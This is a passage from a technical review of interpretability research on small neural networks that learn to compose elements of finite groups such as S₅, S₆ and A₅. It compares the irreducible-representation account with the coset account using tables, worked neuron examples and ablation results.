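| S₅ | 1 | sign, standard-sign, standard, 5d_a | sign, standard-sign |
| S₅ | 2 | sign, standard | sign, standard-sign |
| S₅ | 3 | sign, standard, 5d_b | sign, standard |
| S₅ | 4 | sign, standard | sign, standard |
| S₆ | 1 | 5d_b, standard-sign, 5d_a, standard | 5d_b |
| S₆ | 2 | sign, standard, 5d_b | sign, 5d_b |
| S₆ | 3 | sign, standard-sign, 5d_a, 5d_b, standard | sign, 5d_b |
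| S₆ | 4 | sign, 5d_b, standard-sign, standard | sign, 5d_b |
| A₅ | 1 | standard, 3d_a, 3d_b | 3d_a, 3d_b |
| A₅ | 2 | standard, 3d_a, 3d_b | 3d_a, 3d_b |
| A₅ | 3 | 3d_a, 5d_a, standard | 5d_a, 3d_b, 3d_a |
| A₅ | 4 | 5d_a, 3d_a, standard, 3d_b | standard |

(The standard irrep has five dimensions for S₆ and four for A₅. The labels 5d_a and 5d_b refer to different irreps in different groups.)

All eight S₆ networks used only the sign irrep and the four five-dimensional irreps. By the d²/|G| rule, the five larger irreps, which have 9 to 16 dimensions, hold about 86% of a random network's weights. After training, however, the irreps each network used accounted for about 99% or more of its embeddings. An irrep's share of the initial weights is therefore a poor predictor of whether a network will learn it.

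Dimension was a weaker predictor of which irreps networks learn than Chughtai and colleagues had expected. They thought networks would learn the simplest irreps that solve the task, which for S₅ are standard and standard-sign, with no preference between the two. Some networks also learned five-dimensional irreps, and the standard irrep appeared much more often than standard-sign. The second result surprised them because standard-sign gives better performance for the same total weight.

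All irreducible characters of S₅ have the same average square, so they can be compared directly by how far the correct answer's score is above the next-best score. This lead is 2 for standard, 3 for standard-sign, 4 for the two five-dimensional irreps and 5 for the six-dimensional one. The lead doesn't explain how often each irrep appears, because the six-dimensional irrep has the largest lead and is the only one missing. Low dimension doesn't explain the frequencies either. Wu and colleagues later proposed an explanation based on the size of the smallest set of vectors that each irrep can permute.

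No later study seems to have repeated the 50-run count. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅, but the frequencies they set out to explain are those from 2023. Stander and colleagues found sign neurons in all their networks, including 100 trained on S₆. This agrees with the high frequency of the sign irrep on S₅ but is harder to reconcile with the first S₆ run in the table. That run used the same kind of network and does not have the sign irrep even at the low threshold.

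Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, trained two-layer transformers on S₅ with 20 seeds. For each hidden neuron, Sivasankar averaged the output over all inputs with the same answer and identified the strongest irrep of more than one dimension, after correcting for size. In all 20 runs, at least 60% of the neurons came to share a strongest irrep before the network generalised. At that stage, one-dimensional irreps accounted for about 10% of the averaged output on S₅, close to the sign irrep's share of the weights in the main network of Chughtai and colleagues. On D₁₆, the symmetries of a polygon with 16 corners, they accounted for 49%. These results support the finding that networks concentrate on few irreps. They don't test the 2023 frequencies, because Sivasankar measured how many neurons shared a strongest irrep, not which irrep it was.

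### The order in which networks learn irreps

On S₅, networks learned the sign irrep first, both on average over the 50 runs and in all eight S₅ runs in the table. Even MLPs too small to generalise learned it early. Some small networks that did generalise dropped it late in training, apparently to make room for a larger irrep, so the final list of key irreps can omit one that the network used earlier.

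The sign irrep had no such priority in the cyclic and dihedral groups. Of twelve MLPs trained on C₁₁₈, D₅₉ and D₆₁, five learned it first, five learned it between third and eighth, and two never learned it. The other nontrivial irreps of these groups are all two-dimensional, so if networks learned irreps in order of dimension, they would learn the sign irrep first every time.

A₅ is a better test of that rule because its non-trivial irreps have three different dimensions. None of the four MLPs followed the rule. Two learned the four-dimensional irrep first, and one learned the five-dimensional irrep first. The other learned a three-dimensional irrep first, but then learned the five-dimensional irrep before the four-dimensional one.

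An irrep learned late in training can still lower the test loss. In one S₅ run, the test loss fell sharply when the network first generalised, then levelled off. It fell sharply again after the network learned 5d_b, at about 100,000 epochs.

*Sequential Group Composition* nevertheless presents a theory in which networks learn lower-dimensional irreps first, and describes this as a form of the strong universality that Chughtai and colleagues had looked for. The theory covers products of any number of elements. It predicts a stronger preference for lower-dimensional irreps when the products are longer, and only a slight one for products of two elements, which would explain why the 2023 experiments did not show a clear order.

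This result does not settle which irreps the 2023 networks of Chughtai and colleagues should learn. It applies to networks with polynomial activations, extremely small initial weights and a squared-error loss. Such a network, if wide enough, keeps adding irreps until it can reproduce the target exactly, whereas the 2023 networks stopped at a few. For one-hot inputs, the theory also gives the same priority to real irreps of the same dimension, so it can't explain why the standard irrep should appear more often than standard-sign.

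### Weak and strong universality

Chughtai and colleagues distinguish the weak universality hypothesis, that all networks draw on one family of solutions, from the strong one, that they all learn the same members of that family. They conclude that their results support the weak hypothesis and count against the strong one.

Chughtai and colleagues argue for weak universality because their other networks gave similar measurements to the main S₅ network. In all 56 runs, the key irreps accounted for at least 90% of the embeddings. Removing the ρ(ab) directions of those irreps from the hidden layer made every network do worse than uniform guessing, even on its training pairs. The parts of the hidden layer that GCR identifies were therefore necessary in every run.

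The ρ(ab) directions were not always sufficient on their own. When Chughtai and colleagues kept only these directions, the loss fell in all the MLPs trained on S₅, S₆, A₅ and the dihedral groups. But it rose by a factor of 300 or more in six of the eight MLPs trained on cyclic groups, and from 0.00000016 to 1.01 in one C₁₁₈ transformer. That transformer must also have relied on something else in its hidden layer. These results weaken the claim that GCR is entirely responsible for performance in every group.

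Theory gives some independent support for a common family. He et al. proved that, in the networks they analyse, each neuron settles on a single non-trivial irrep with probability one over the random initial weights. The theorem does not guarantee that a neuron will settle on the same irrep in every run.

The case against strong universality is that different runs learn different representations. The four transformers trained on C₁₁₃ learned the frequencies {16, 30, 56}, {43, 53, 52, 49}, {25, 56, 33, 19} and {11, 12, 18}. Only frequency 56 appears in more than one list. If the networks had drawn their frequencies at random from the 56 available, we would expect between one and two repeats.

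Strong universality could not have held on C₁₁₃, because the group's symmetry puts all nonzero frequencies on an equal footing. If we rename every element rᵏ as r³ᵏ, the multiplication table is still correct, because 3(j + k) = 3j + 3k, but a network that used frequency 3 now uses frequency 1. Since 113 is prime, some renaming of this kind turns any nonzero frequency into any other. The one-hot inputs are only labels, and the random initial weights have the same distribution for every label. Only the particular initial weights and the choice of training pairs can therefore make a network favor one frequency over another. The same argument applies to the two-dimensional irreps of D₅₉ and D₆₁ and to the two three-dimensional irreps of A₅.

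On S₅, no renaming of the group elements exchanges two irreps, so differences between the irreps could in principle have led every network to learn the same ones. The 50 S₅ runs are therefore the most informative evidence against strong universality. The learned irreps vary between these runs even though symmetry does not force them to. The variation isn't uniformly random, however, since standard and standard-sign have the same dimension but are learned at very different frequencies.

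The groups with four seeds have too few runs to estimate how often networks learn each irrep. Two runs that disagree are enough to refute the claim that all networks learn the same irreps, but an irrep that appears in 40% of runs would be missing from all four about 13% of the time. Even with 50 runs, the six-dimensional irrep of S₅ could plausibly never appear if its true frequency were as high as about 6%.

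All four S₆ transformers learned 5d_b, but so few runs can easily suggest a preference where there is none. S₆ has an unusual symmetry that exchanges 5d_b with either the standard irrep or standard-sign, depending on which of the two remaining 5-dimensional irreps the label refers to, so random initial weights and training pairs can't favour 5d_b over its partner. If each network learned exactly one of the two, all four would learn 5d_b one time in 16 by chance, and a training set shared by all the runs could make that outcome more likely.

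### Different algorithms, or different settings of one?

If GCR is correct, networks that use different irreps, such as the standard irrep and 5d_a, store different matrices but carry out the same three steps. On C₁₁₃, two networks that use one frequency each could even be identical except for how the group elements are labeled. This kind of variation would be a limited problem for interpretability, because researchers could describe the algorithm once and list the possible irreps. Chughtai and colleagues compare such a list to the periodic table. Researchers would still need to study many networks to complete it, because the main S₅ network used only two of the six non-trivial irreps.

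This reading assumes that the networks implement GCR. Wu and colleagues found that every S₅ network they examined had neurons confined to single irreps, but their own, more detailed account of the computation fitted only about half of the networks. The evidence that the networks share a family of features is therefore stronger than the evidence that they share an algorithm.

The list of key irreps may also be too coarse to tell solutions apart. Two of the S₅ MLPs have the same list, sign and standard, but the two characters explain 84.8% of the variance of the logits in one and 59.3% in the other. In the two S₅ transformers with that list, they explain 59.06% and 59.07%. In the three S₆ transformers that use sign and 5d_b, the figures are 65.7%, 49.5% and 49.6%. The near-identical values suggest that networks may use the same irreps in a small number of distinct ways.

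Networks can also behave similarly despite learning different irreps. Stander and colleagues found neurons that responded to the cosets of a pentagon's symmetry group, a ten-element subgroup of S₅. The weights of these neurons were concentrated on one of the two five-dimensional irreps, and which one varied between runs. Under GCR, these count as different circuits, but Stander and colleagues report that they behave identically.

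## Could the networks be tracking cosets instead?

The pentagon neurons illustrate a general claim by Stander and colleagues that the networks compose permutations by working out which cosets the product belongs to. They first posted their paper in 2023 and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. When they repeated the S₅ and S₆ experiments of Chughtai and colleagues, they saw the same concentration on a few irreps. But when they looked at the neurons' weights one group element at a time, they noticed that many neurons had only a handful of distinct values, and that an element's value depended only on its coset of some subgroup.

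On the coset account, the embeddings store which cosets a and b belong to. The hidden layer combines this information to test whether ab lies in particular cosets, and the unembedding favours the one permutation that fits all the results.

The hidden layer's step is the hard part, because where a and b each send object 5 does not determine where ab sends it. It is easier to check whether ab sends 5 to a particular object, such as 1. This happens exactly when b sends 5 to the object that a sends to 1, so the network only has to find where b sends 5 and which object a sends to 1, and compare them.

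Both pieces of information specify cosets. Where b sends 5 determines b's left coset of the stabiliser H₅, and which object a sends to 1 determines a's right coset of H₁. These two subgroups are conjugate, and the 24 permutations that send 5 to 1 form both a left coset of H₅ and a right coset of H₁.

### How one neuron compares two cosets

A neuron can check whether two labels match by subtracting one from the other. In an example from Stander and colleagues, the neuron's left input is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on which right coset of H₁ contains a. The right input has matching values of opposite sign on the left cosets of H₅. The order of the values doesn't matter, so suppose they follow the order of the objects. The table shows the sum of the two inputs before the ReLU.

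| | b sends 5 to 1 (−4) | b sends 5 to 2 (−2) | b sends 5 to 3 (0) | b sends 5 to 4 (+2) | b sends 5 to 5 (+4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a sends 1 to 1 (+4) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| a sends 2 to 1 (+2) | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| a sends 3 to 1 (0) | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| a sends 4 to 1 (−2) | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| a sends 5 to 1 (−4) | −8 | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 |

The sum is zero only on the diagonal, where b sends 5 to the object that a sends to 1, and there ab sends 5 to 1. (Stander and colleagues, who treat permutations as shuffles of a list, describe this coset as the permutations that send 1 to 5.)

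For example, suppose a swaps 1 and 2. It sends 2 to 1, so the left input is 2. If b swaps 2 and 5, it sends 5 to 2, so the right input is −2 and the two inputs cancel. The product sends 5 to 2 and then to 1, as it should. If b swaps 3 and 5 instead, the right input is 0, the sum is 2, and the product sends 5 to 3.

The five values must all be different. If two cosets had the same value, the inputs would also cancel for some products outside the shared coset.

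Of the 25 combinations in the table, 5 cancel, 10 have a positive sum and 10 have a negative sum. The ReLU leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A positive output therefore rules out the shared coset, but an output of zero can mean either that the inputs cancelled or that their sum was negative.

Each combination covers 24 × 24 = 576 of the 14,400 possible inputs. The neuron's output is zero for 8,640 inputs, and the product sends 5 to 1 in only 2,880 of these. An output of zero therefore raises the chance that the product sends 5 to 1 from one in five to one in three. Stander and colleagues say that the product is "only probably in the coset" when a neuron doesn't fire, which is too strong for this neuron.

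A second neuron with all its input signs reversed removes the ambiguity. It fires for exactly the ten combinations that the first neuron's ReLU sets to zero because their sum is negative. The two outputs therefore add up to the absolute value of the sum, and both are zero only if ab sends 5 to 1. The sign circuit uses the same method with the two cosets of A₅. When Stander and colleagues replaced every ReLU in their trained networks with an absolute value, the loss fell.

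In the trained networks, the number of neurons per coset ranged from 1 to 15, with a median of about four. Neurons for the same coset also had similar effects on the logits. The mean correlation between their unembedding weights was 0.81, compared with −0.002 for neurons from different conjugates of the same subgroup. The network therefore seems to pool its neurons by coset.

The comparison works for any subgroup H, not only for stabilisers. Let K = g⁻¹Hg be a conjugate of H, so that the right coset Hg is also the left coset gK. If a lies in the right coset Hx, then ab lies in Hg exactly when b lies in x⁻¹gK. So each right coset of H has exactly one partner among the left cosets of K, and a neuron can give the two partners values that cancel.

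### Identifying a permutation from 25 tests

The example neuron and its partner test whether ab sends 5 to 1. There are 25 such tests, one for each choice of an object and a place to send it. Each test uses the right cosets of one stabiliser for a and the left cosets of another (or the same one) for b.

For each object, exactly one of the five tests gives zero, and that test shows where the product sends the object. If a swaps 1 and 2 and b swaps 2 and 5, the product is 25341. The tests for sending 1 to 2, 2 to 5, 3 to 3, 4 to 4 and 5 to 1 give zero. The other 20 tests give a positive number, and no other permutation produces this pattern.

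The unembedding does not need to decode the pattern explicitly. When a neuron fires, it lowers the logits of the permutations in its coset relative to all the others. Each candidate c belongs to the cosets of five tests, one for each object, so its score can be written as follows, where v is the list of values 4, 2, 0, −2, −4:

```
score(c)  =  − Σⱼ | v( a⁻¹(c(j)) ) − v( b(j) ) |        j = 1, …, 5
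```

The j-th term is zero when a⁻¹(c(j)) = b(j), that is, when c and ab send object j to the same place. The correct answer scores 0. A wrong candidate differs from ab on at least two objects, because two permutations cannot differ in only one place. Each difference lowers the score by at least 2, so the correct answer scores at least 4 higher than any wrong one.

This network solves S₅ exactly with 50 neurons, two for each test, and needs no bias in either layer. Forty neurons would be enough, because the places of four objects determine the place of the fifth. A trained network with about four neurons for each of the 25 cosets would use around 100 of its 128 neurons. The computation in the coset account therefore fits in the hidden layer, unlike the one Chughtai and colleagues used to illustrate GCR.

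### Searching the weights for cosets

That cosets could solve the task does not show that trained networks use them. To look for coset neurons, Stander and colleagues defined a score that measures how nearly constant a function f is on the cosets of a subgroup H:

```
C_H(f)  =  ( sum of the variances of f within each coset of H )  /  ( variance of f on the whole group )
```

Each of a neuron's two input functions can receive a score. In the worked example, the left input is constant on every right coset of H₁, so its score is 0. Its variance on the whole group is 8. If its values also varied within each coset with a variance of 0.08, the total variance would be 8.08 and the score would be 5 × 0.08 / 8.08, or about 0.05.

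The numerator sums the variances within cosets rather than averaging them, so the scale of the score depends on the number of cosets. A function with no coset structure has about the same variance within each coset as on the whole group, so its score is roughly the number of cosets, unless the cosets are very small. For a stabiliser in S₅, which has five cosets, a score below 1 means that differences between cosets account for more than 80% of the variance. The same score means more than 50% for A₅, which has two cosets, and more than 98% for a two-element subgroup, which has 60.

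Two subgroups have scores that don't depend on f. The whole group always scores 1 because it has a single coset. The subgroup that contains only the identity always scores 0 because each of its cosets has one element, so f can't vary within a coset. A search for the lowest score has to exclude this subgroup, because otherwise the search would always select it.

The sum also helps the search choose between nested subgroups. A function that is constant on the cosets of H₁ is also constant on the cosets of every subgroup of H₁, so H₁ and all its subgroups score 0. If the weights contain a little random noise, the variances within cosets are generally no longer 0. Smaller subgroups have more cosets to sum over, so the largest subgroup tends to have the lowest score.

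S₅ has 156 subgroups and S₆ has 1,455, few enough for Stander and colleagues to test every subgroup on every neuron. Across their 128 S₅ networks and 100 S₆ networks, more than 99.2% of the neurons had a score below 1 for some subgroup, and most scores were far lower. In the median S₅ network, 24 of the 128 neurons scored 10⁻⁵ or more, so about four fifths were almost exactly constant on cosets.

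GCR does not predict such low scores, because it does not specify how the neurons combine the matrix entries. An arbitrary combination of the standard irrep's 16 entries would generally have a different value for each of the 120 permutations. Very few combinations have only five or six values, arranged by coset.

The scores also show when this structure appears. One neuron became constant on the cosets of F₂₀, a subgroup with 20 elements and six cosets. After 100,000 training steps, the variance of its left input was 5.23 and its score for F₂₀ was 2.96. By 130,000 steps, the variance had risen to 9.06 and the score had fallen below 10⁻⁵.

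Stander and colleagues treat a score of 1 as the point above which dividing the group into cosets no longer reduces the variance. However, the variance can be reduced even at higher scores. This neuron's earlier score of 2.96 over six cosets means that the average variance within a coset was already only about half of the total. Across the network, the median score fell sharply from around 1 to almost 0 as the validation loss, measured on pairs outside the training set, approached a small value.

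### Removing the neurons that do not fit

If the coset neurons are responsible for the network's accuracy, removing the others should not reduce it. Stander and colleagues removed every neuron whose best score was 1 or more. Accuracy did not change in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks, and it fell to 99% and 98% in the other two.

This result shows less than it seems to, because fewer than 0.8% of the neurons scored that high. That is about one neuron per network, and a network with several neurons for each coset would probably still work after losing one neuron of almost any kind.

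Stricter thresholds give a better test. When Stander and colleagues removed all neurons with a score of at least 10⁻⁵, the median network lost 24 neurons, but at least three quarters of the networks still had an accuracy of 100%. At a threshold of 10⁻⁶, some of those networks began to make mistakes. At 10⁻⁷, the median network lost 42 neurons and still answered every input correctly, although accuracy collapsed in many others. The coset account predicts this collapse, because the neurons removed at that threshold included many that were constant on cosets to within a tiny error.

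The removals show that in most networks, the neurons with the clearest coset structure can do the task by themselves. This doesn't establish that they work by comparing cosets, because the removals only select neurons by the shape of their weights and don't change the computation in those that remain. A neuron that is constant on cosets can also belong to a single irrep, so Chughtai and colleagues could count the same neurons as evidence for GCR.

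*How a network learns a finite group*, a forum post from June 2026, reports a small negative result for two groups of order 104. In networks trained on these groups, the learned irreps already accounted for all the coset information that a probe could find. But the post tested only normal subgroups, while nearly all the coset neurons in S₅ networks depend on subgroups that are not normal.

### Which subgroups appear across runs

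Different S₅ networks use different subgroups, just as they use different irreps. Stander and colleagues describe neurons for every subgroup in the table. The last column is the number of cosets times the number of conjugates, which is how many different cosets a network could test for.

| Subgroup of S₅ | Elements | Cosets | Conjugates | Possible tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₅, the even permutations | 60 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
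| S₄, the stabiliser of one object | 24 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| F₂₀, the maps x → mx + k modulo 5 (m not 0) | 20 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| S₃ × S₂, which keeps a chosen pair together | 12 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| A₄, the even permutations that fix one object | 12 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| The symmetries of a pentagon | 10 | 12 | 6 | 72 |

Every network had only a few neurons for A₅. These sign neurons cannot solve the task alone. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026) proves that a network whose embeddings contain only the parities of a and b can get at most one answer in 60 right on S₅, however deep it is and however long it trains.

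Given enough neurons, a network could solve the task using any one of the other subgroups in the table, together with its conjugates. The tests for these subgroups determine the product up to an element that all the conjugates share. These shared elements form a normal subgroup, which in S₅ contains only the identity unless the original subgroup contains A₅. When the conjugates share only the identity, the tests leave one candidate for the product.

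Even so, the networks used some of these subgroups more than others. Every network had at least a few neurons for the stabilisers of single objects, which are copies of S₄ in S₅ and of S₅ in S₆. When a network relied mainly on one type of subgroup, it was usually this one. In S₅, this type also has the smallest complete set of tests among the subgroups in the table that can solve the task. That may partly explain why it was used more, but it does not explain why many networks used a mixture of subgroups.

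Often, many subgroups had only one or two neurons each. One or two neurons cannot carry out the 25 or more tests needed to identify a permutation, so they can at most add to the lead that other neurons have already given the correct answer.

S₆ has subgroups of this kind that no other symmetric group has. Besides the six copies of S₅ that each fix one object, it contains six exceptional copies that fix none and are not conjugate to the first six. It also contains exceptional copies of A₅, and Stander and colleagues found neurons for both types.

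A network can use the exceptional copies of S₅ in the same way as the stabilisers. The six conjugates have six cosets each, so they also provide 36 tests, but these tests don't check whether a permutation sends a particular object to a particular place. The unusual symmetry of S₆ that exchanges pairs of its five-dimensional irreps also exchanges the stabilisers with the exceptional copies, so both types should appear equally often over many runs with independently chosen training pairs.

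## Why did the same measurements fit both accounts?

Stander and colleagues accept much of the evidence for GCR, including the correlation between the logits and the characters of a few irreps, but disagree about what produces it. On S₅, counting cosets and computing characters can give the same logits, so the correlation alone isn't enough to tell which one a network does.

### Counting shared cosets gives a character

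Suppose a network scores each candidate c by counting the objects that c and ab send to the same place. This is the number of stabiliser cosets that contain both c and ab. The permutation c⁻¹ab leaves an object in place exactly when ab and c send that object to the same place, so:

```
score(c)  =  number of objects that c⁻¹ab leaves in place
          =  1 + χ(c⁻¹ab)
          =  1 + χ(abc⁻¹)          χ = character of the standard irrep
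```

The second line holds because the standard character of a permutation is the number of objects it leaves in place, minus one. The third holds because c⁻¹ab and abc⁻¹ are conjugate, and conjugate elements have the same trace. For example, if ab = 25341 and c = 52341, the two agree on objects 3, 4 and 5, so the count is 3. They differ by a swap, whose standard character is 2. The extra 1 raises every candidate's score equally, so it doesn't change the answer.

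The same reasoning works for any subgroup H. The elements ab and c lie in the same left coset of a conjugate of H exactly when that conjugate contains c⁻¹ab. The number of conjugates that contain c⁻¹ab is proportional to the number of left cosets of H that c⁻¹ab fixes. The number of fixed cosets is the trace of the matrix for c⁻¹ab in the permutation representation on the cosets of H, so the number of conjugates is proportional to the sum of the characters of that representation's irreducible parts at c⁻¹ab.

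One part is always the trivial irrep. If there is only one other part, ρ, the count is proportional to 1 + χ_ρ, and the two accounts predict the same logits up to an additive constant and a scale factor. Stander and colleagues state this condition and prove that it holds for the stabilisers of single objects in every symmetric group. Three of the subgroups for which they describe neurons in S₅ satisfy it.

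| Subgroup of S₅ | Cosets | Parts other than the trivial irrep | Two parts in all? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₅ | 2 | sign | yes |
| S₄ | 5 | standard | yes |
| F₂₀ | 6 | one five-dimensional irrep | yes |
| S₃ × S₂ | 10 | standard, the other five-dimensional irrep | no |
| A₄ | 10 | sign, standard, standard-sign | no |
| The symmetries of a pentagon | 12 | sign, both five-dimensional irreps | no |

In each row, the dimensions of the parts add up to the number of cosets, including 1 for the trivial irrep.

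### What the 2023 measurements would show in a coset network

The 50-neuron network from the previous section is idealised. Real coset neurons do not count perfectly, because their output depends on how far apart two labels are as well as on whether they match. But we can calculate exactly what results the idealised network would give on the measurements that Chughtai and colleagues made.

| Measurement | GCR | 50-neuron coset network | Main S₅ network in 2023 |
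|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings outside the key irreps | none | none | 0.00% |
| Standard neurons: ρ(a), ρ(b), ρ(ab), rest | not specified | 38.8%, 38.8%, 11.8%, 10.6% | 39.6%, 37.1%, 11.3%, 12.1% |
| Matrices ρ(ab) recoverable from the hidden layer | yes | yes, exactly | yes, almost exactly |
| Logit variance explained by characters | all, apart from ReLU errors | 53% | 84.8% |
| Remove the ρ(ab) directions | fails | fails | worse than guessing |
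| Use only ρ(ab) | works | works with a larger lead | loss falls |

The embeddings fit both accounts because a function that is constant on the cosets of a stabiliser contains only the trivial and standard irreps. The coset network's five values, 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, add up to zero, so the trivial part is zero. Measuring this network's embeddings would therefore show only the standard irrep.

One neuron in the hidden layer tests whether ab sends 5 to 1. Its average output over all pairs a and b with the same product is 0 if that product sends 5 to 1, and 2 otherwise. These two averages account for 11.8% of the neuron's variance, which is its ρ(ab) share. Its average outputs for each a and for each b account for 38.8% each, leaving 10.6% that none of these averages explain.

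These figures, including the remainder, are close to the measured ones. Chughtai and colleagues had attributed the remainder to the difficulty of multiplying matrices with ReLUs, but a neuron that only compares labels leaves one of about the same size. The exact shares depend on the five values, so the close match is partly luck, but GCR doesn't predict any particular shares.

The coset network's logits only partly follow the standard character, with a correlation of 0.73, because a wrong candidate gets a lower logit when the mismatched labels are farther apart. The character explains 53% of the variance in these logits, which is less than in the main network but within the range of 39% to 85% that Chughtai and colleagues found over four S₅ runs. If different neurons arranged the five values in different orders, the distances would tend to average out, and the logits would come closer to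 a pure count of mismatches.

The deletions also give the same results. For every candidate, the five relevant tests use each of the five labels once, so the parts of their outputs that depend only on a or only on b add the same total to every candidate. Removing those parts doesn't change the gaps between the candidates' scores. If only the ρ(ab) part remains, each mismatch lowers a candidate's score by exactly 4 points, and the correct answer's smallest lead rises from 4 to 8. This would explain why keeping only the ρ(ab) directions lowered the loss in the S₅ networks. If we instead remove the ρ(ab) part, the correct answer gets only an average score, which is lower than the scores of some candidates that differ from it by a swap.

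### Did the networks multiply matrices?

The papers conflict most clearly over the second step of GCR. Chughtai and colleagues extracted the matrices ρ(ab) from the hidden layer, whereas Stander and colleagues found no matrix multiplication beyond the sign irrep.

Both findings can be correct. In the 50-neuron network, the ρ(ab) part of each test has one value if the product sends object j to place k, and another if it doesn't. Apart from an added constant and a scale factor, this value is an entry of the product's permutation matrix. The 25 tests give all 25 entries, and a change of coordinates turns them into the standard matrix ρ(ab). The 2023 procedure would therefore recover the matrices perfectly from a network designed to compare cosets.

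This network's embeddings, however, do not contain the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b). For each a, the left embedding contains only the five values, in an order that depends on a. Only four of them are independent, because they add up to zero. They are the coordinates of one fixed vector after ρ(a) acts on it, whereas the full matrix has 16 independent entries. The same is true of b. The hidden layer can therefore contain the complete matrix ρ(ab) even though the embeddings contain neither of the matrices that GCR multiplies.

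Chughtai and colleagues attribute 17 independent directions to their main network's embeddings, but that number is only an upper limit. The percentages they report show that the embeddings contain nothing outside these directions, but not that the embeddings use all 17. A network that used only four of the standard representation's 16 directions would have the same percentages. Counting the directions in use would better test whether the embeddings hold whole matrices.

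There is still a sense in which a coset network multiplies matrices. Let P(g) be the permutation matrix of g. The entry of P(ab) for object j and place k is:

```
P(ab)ₖⱼ  =  Σᵢ  P(a)ₖᵢ · P(b)ᵢⱼ
```

The i-th term is 1 if b sends j to i and a sends i to k, and 0 otherwise. At most one term can be 1. A coset neuron and its partner detect whether any term is 1 by subtracting one label from another, without computing the five products. So the hidden layer does contain the quantity that GCR describes, but the recovered matrices do not show that the network computed it by multiplying entries of ρ(a) and ρ(b). For the sign irrep, the two methods are the same, because comparing two signs is equivalent to multiplying them.

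Chughtai and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but the two groups were in contact. Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for discussions throughout the project and Nanda for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]".

### What separates the accounts

Chughtai and colleagues had seen signs of cosets in their own network. In an appendix, they plot the embeddings with t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional points in the plane and is designed to keep close neighbours together. The permutations formed clusters that matched the cosets of a subgroup with 12 elements. The subgroup varied between runs, and because t-SNE is partly random, the researchers were unsure whether the clusters meant anything.

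Stander and colleagues later found that single neurons are nearly constant on cosets, which is much stronger evidence. The pattern extends beyond permutation groups. *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*, by McCracken, Wei and colleagues, also reports that neurons concentrate on cosets or approximate cosets.

Stander and colleagues also argue that the two accounts can't be equivalent, because subgroups and irreps can't correspond one to one. S₅ has seven irreps but far more subgroups, and the gap widens quickly in larger groups. S₁₂ has 77 irreps and more than 10 billion subgroups.

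The name of an irrep does not always determine a subgroup, but counting every subgroup exaggerates the mismatch between subgroups and irreps. Conjugate subgroups have the same irreps in their permutation representations, and the 156 subgroups of S₅ fall into only 19 conjugacy classes, of which the networks used about six. For A₅, S₄ and F₂₀, each subgroup goes with a single non-trivial irrep, so the mismatch in numbers doesn't help distinguish the two accounts.

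The pentagon neurons used different five-dimensional irreps in different runs but reportedly behaved identically. This would be a more direct test if the runs had used the same subgroup, but they may have differed in their subgroups as well as their irreps. The pentagon's symmetry group lies inside F₂₀, so any function that is constant on the cosets of F₂₀ is also constant on the pentagon's cosets. One of the two irreps occurs exactly once in the permutation representation of each subgroup, so the two representations must contain the same copy of it. A pentagon neuron that uses only this irrep is therefore also constant on the larger cosets of F₂₀, and we could equally call it an F₂₀ neuron.

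S₃ × S₂ would be a cleaner example, because its neurons could use either the standard irrep or a five-dimensional one, and the only larger subgroup containing it is S₅ itself. Stander and colleagues report seeing circuits use any of the available irreps when a subgroup had several. Even so, "identical" behaviour can only mean that the circuits test for the same cosets, since circuits whose logits follow different characters will rank the wrong candidates differently.

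The output weights provide another comparison. Besides the mean correlations between neurons, Stander and colleagues report how widely the correlations varied, and a baseline.

| Pairs of neurons | Mean correlation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Same coset | 0.814 | 0.445 |
| Same conjugacy class of subgroups only | −0.002 | 0.222 |
| Baseline | −0.003 | 0.163 |

They conclude that the network groups neurons by coset rather than by irrep, because neurons from the same conjugacy class often share an irrep but have uncorrelated output weights. The near-zero mean correlation is weak evidence for this, because under GCR, neurons of the standard irrep can use any combination of 16 matrix entries, and unrelated combinations would also have an average correlation of about zero.

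The correlation of 0.814 is more informative, since GCR doesn't explain why neurons should form groups with nearly the same output weights. But the grouping is imperfect. Correlations can't exceed 1, so with a mean of 0.814 and a standard deviation of 0.445, some pairs for the same coset must have negative correlations.

Stander and colleagues also say that GCR does not predict the results of their interventions on trained networks, such as replacing every ReLU with an absolute value.

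### What cosets do not explain

The coset account has a gap too, because it does not explain why each neuron uses a single irrep. Wu and colleagues point out that a function that is constant on cosets can always include a constant part, which belongs to the trivial irrep, and can often combine several other irreps.

Weight decay may explain why the constant part is missing. Adding the same number to all of a neuron's left inputs and subtracting it from all its right inputs doesn't change their sum. The squared inputs are smallest when each side averages zero, so weight decay would tend to remove the constant. For subgroups that satisfy the two-part condition, this leaves only one irrep.

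A neuron that compares cosets of S₃ × S₂ doesn't necessarily use only one irrep. The ten cosets correspond to the ten pairs of five objects, and the neuron could compare them by giving the pairs any ten different values. To use only the standard irrep, it must assign each object a number, with the five numbers adding up to zero, and give each pair the sum of its two objects' numbers. To use only the five-dimensional irrep, it must give the four pairs that contain any particular object values that add up to zero. Ten values chosen only to be different would almost always mix the two irreps.

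Stander and colleagues say they can't explain why this mixing doesn't happen. They suspect it is related to training's tendency to maximise the correct answer's lead for a given size of weights. They see no real connection between what a circuit does and which irrep it uses.

Using only one irrep doesn't imply coset structure either. Wu and colleagues give the standard character as a counterexample. It uses one irrep, but it has its highest value only at the identity, so it can't be constant on the cosets of any subgroup with more than one element. Yet the neurons in all the S₅ networks they examined had both properties, and their ρ-set account starts from functions that must have both.

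## Is there one description that covers both?

Any description of these networks has to account for neurons that use a single irrep and are also nearly constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues offered one in a paper posted in 2024 and presented at ICLR in 2025. Their description adds a small set of vectors that the irrep's matrices permute. They use a and b for vectors, so from here on the two inputs are x and y, and a candidate answer is z.

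### Vectors that a representation permutes

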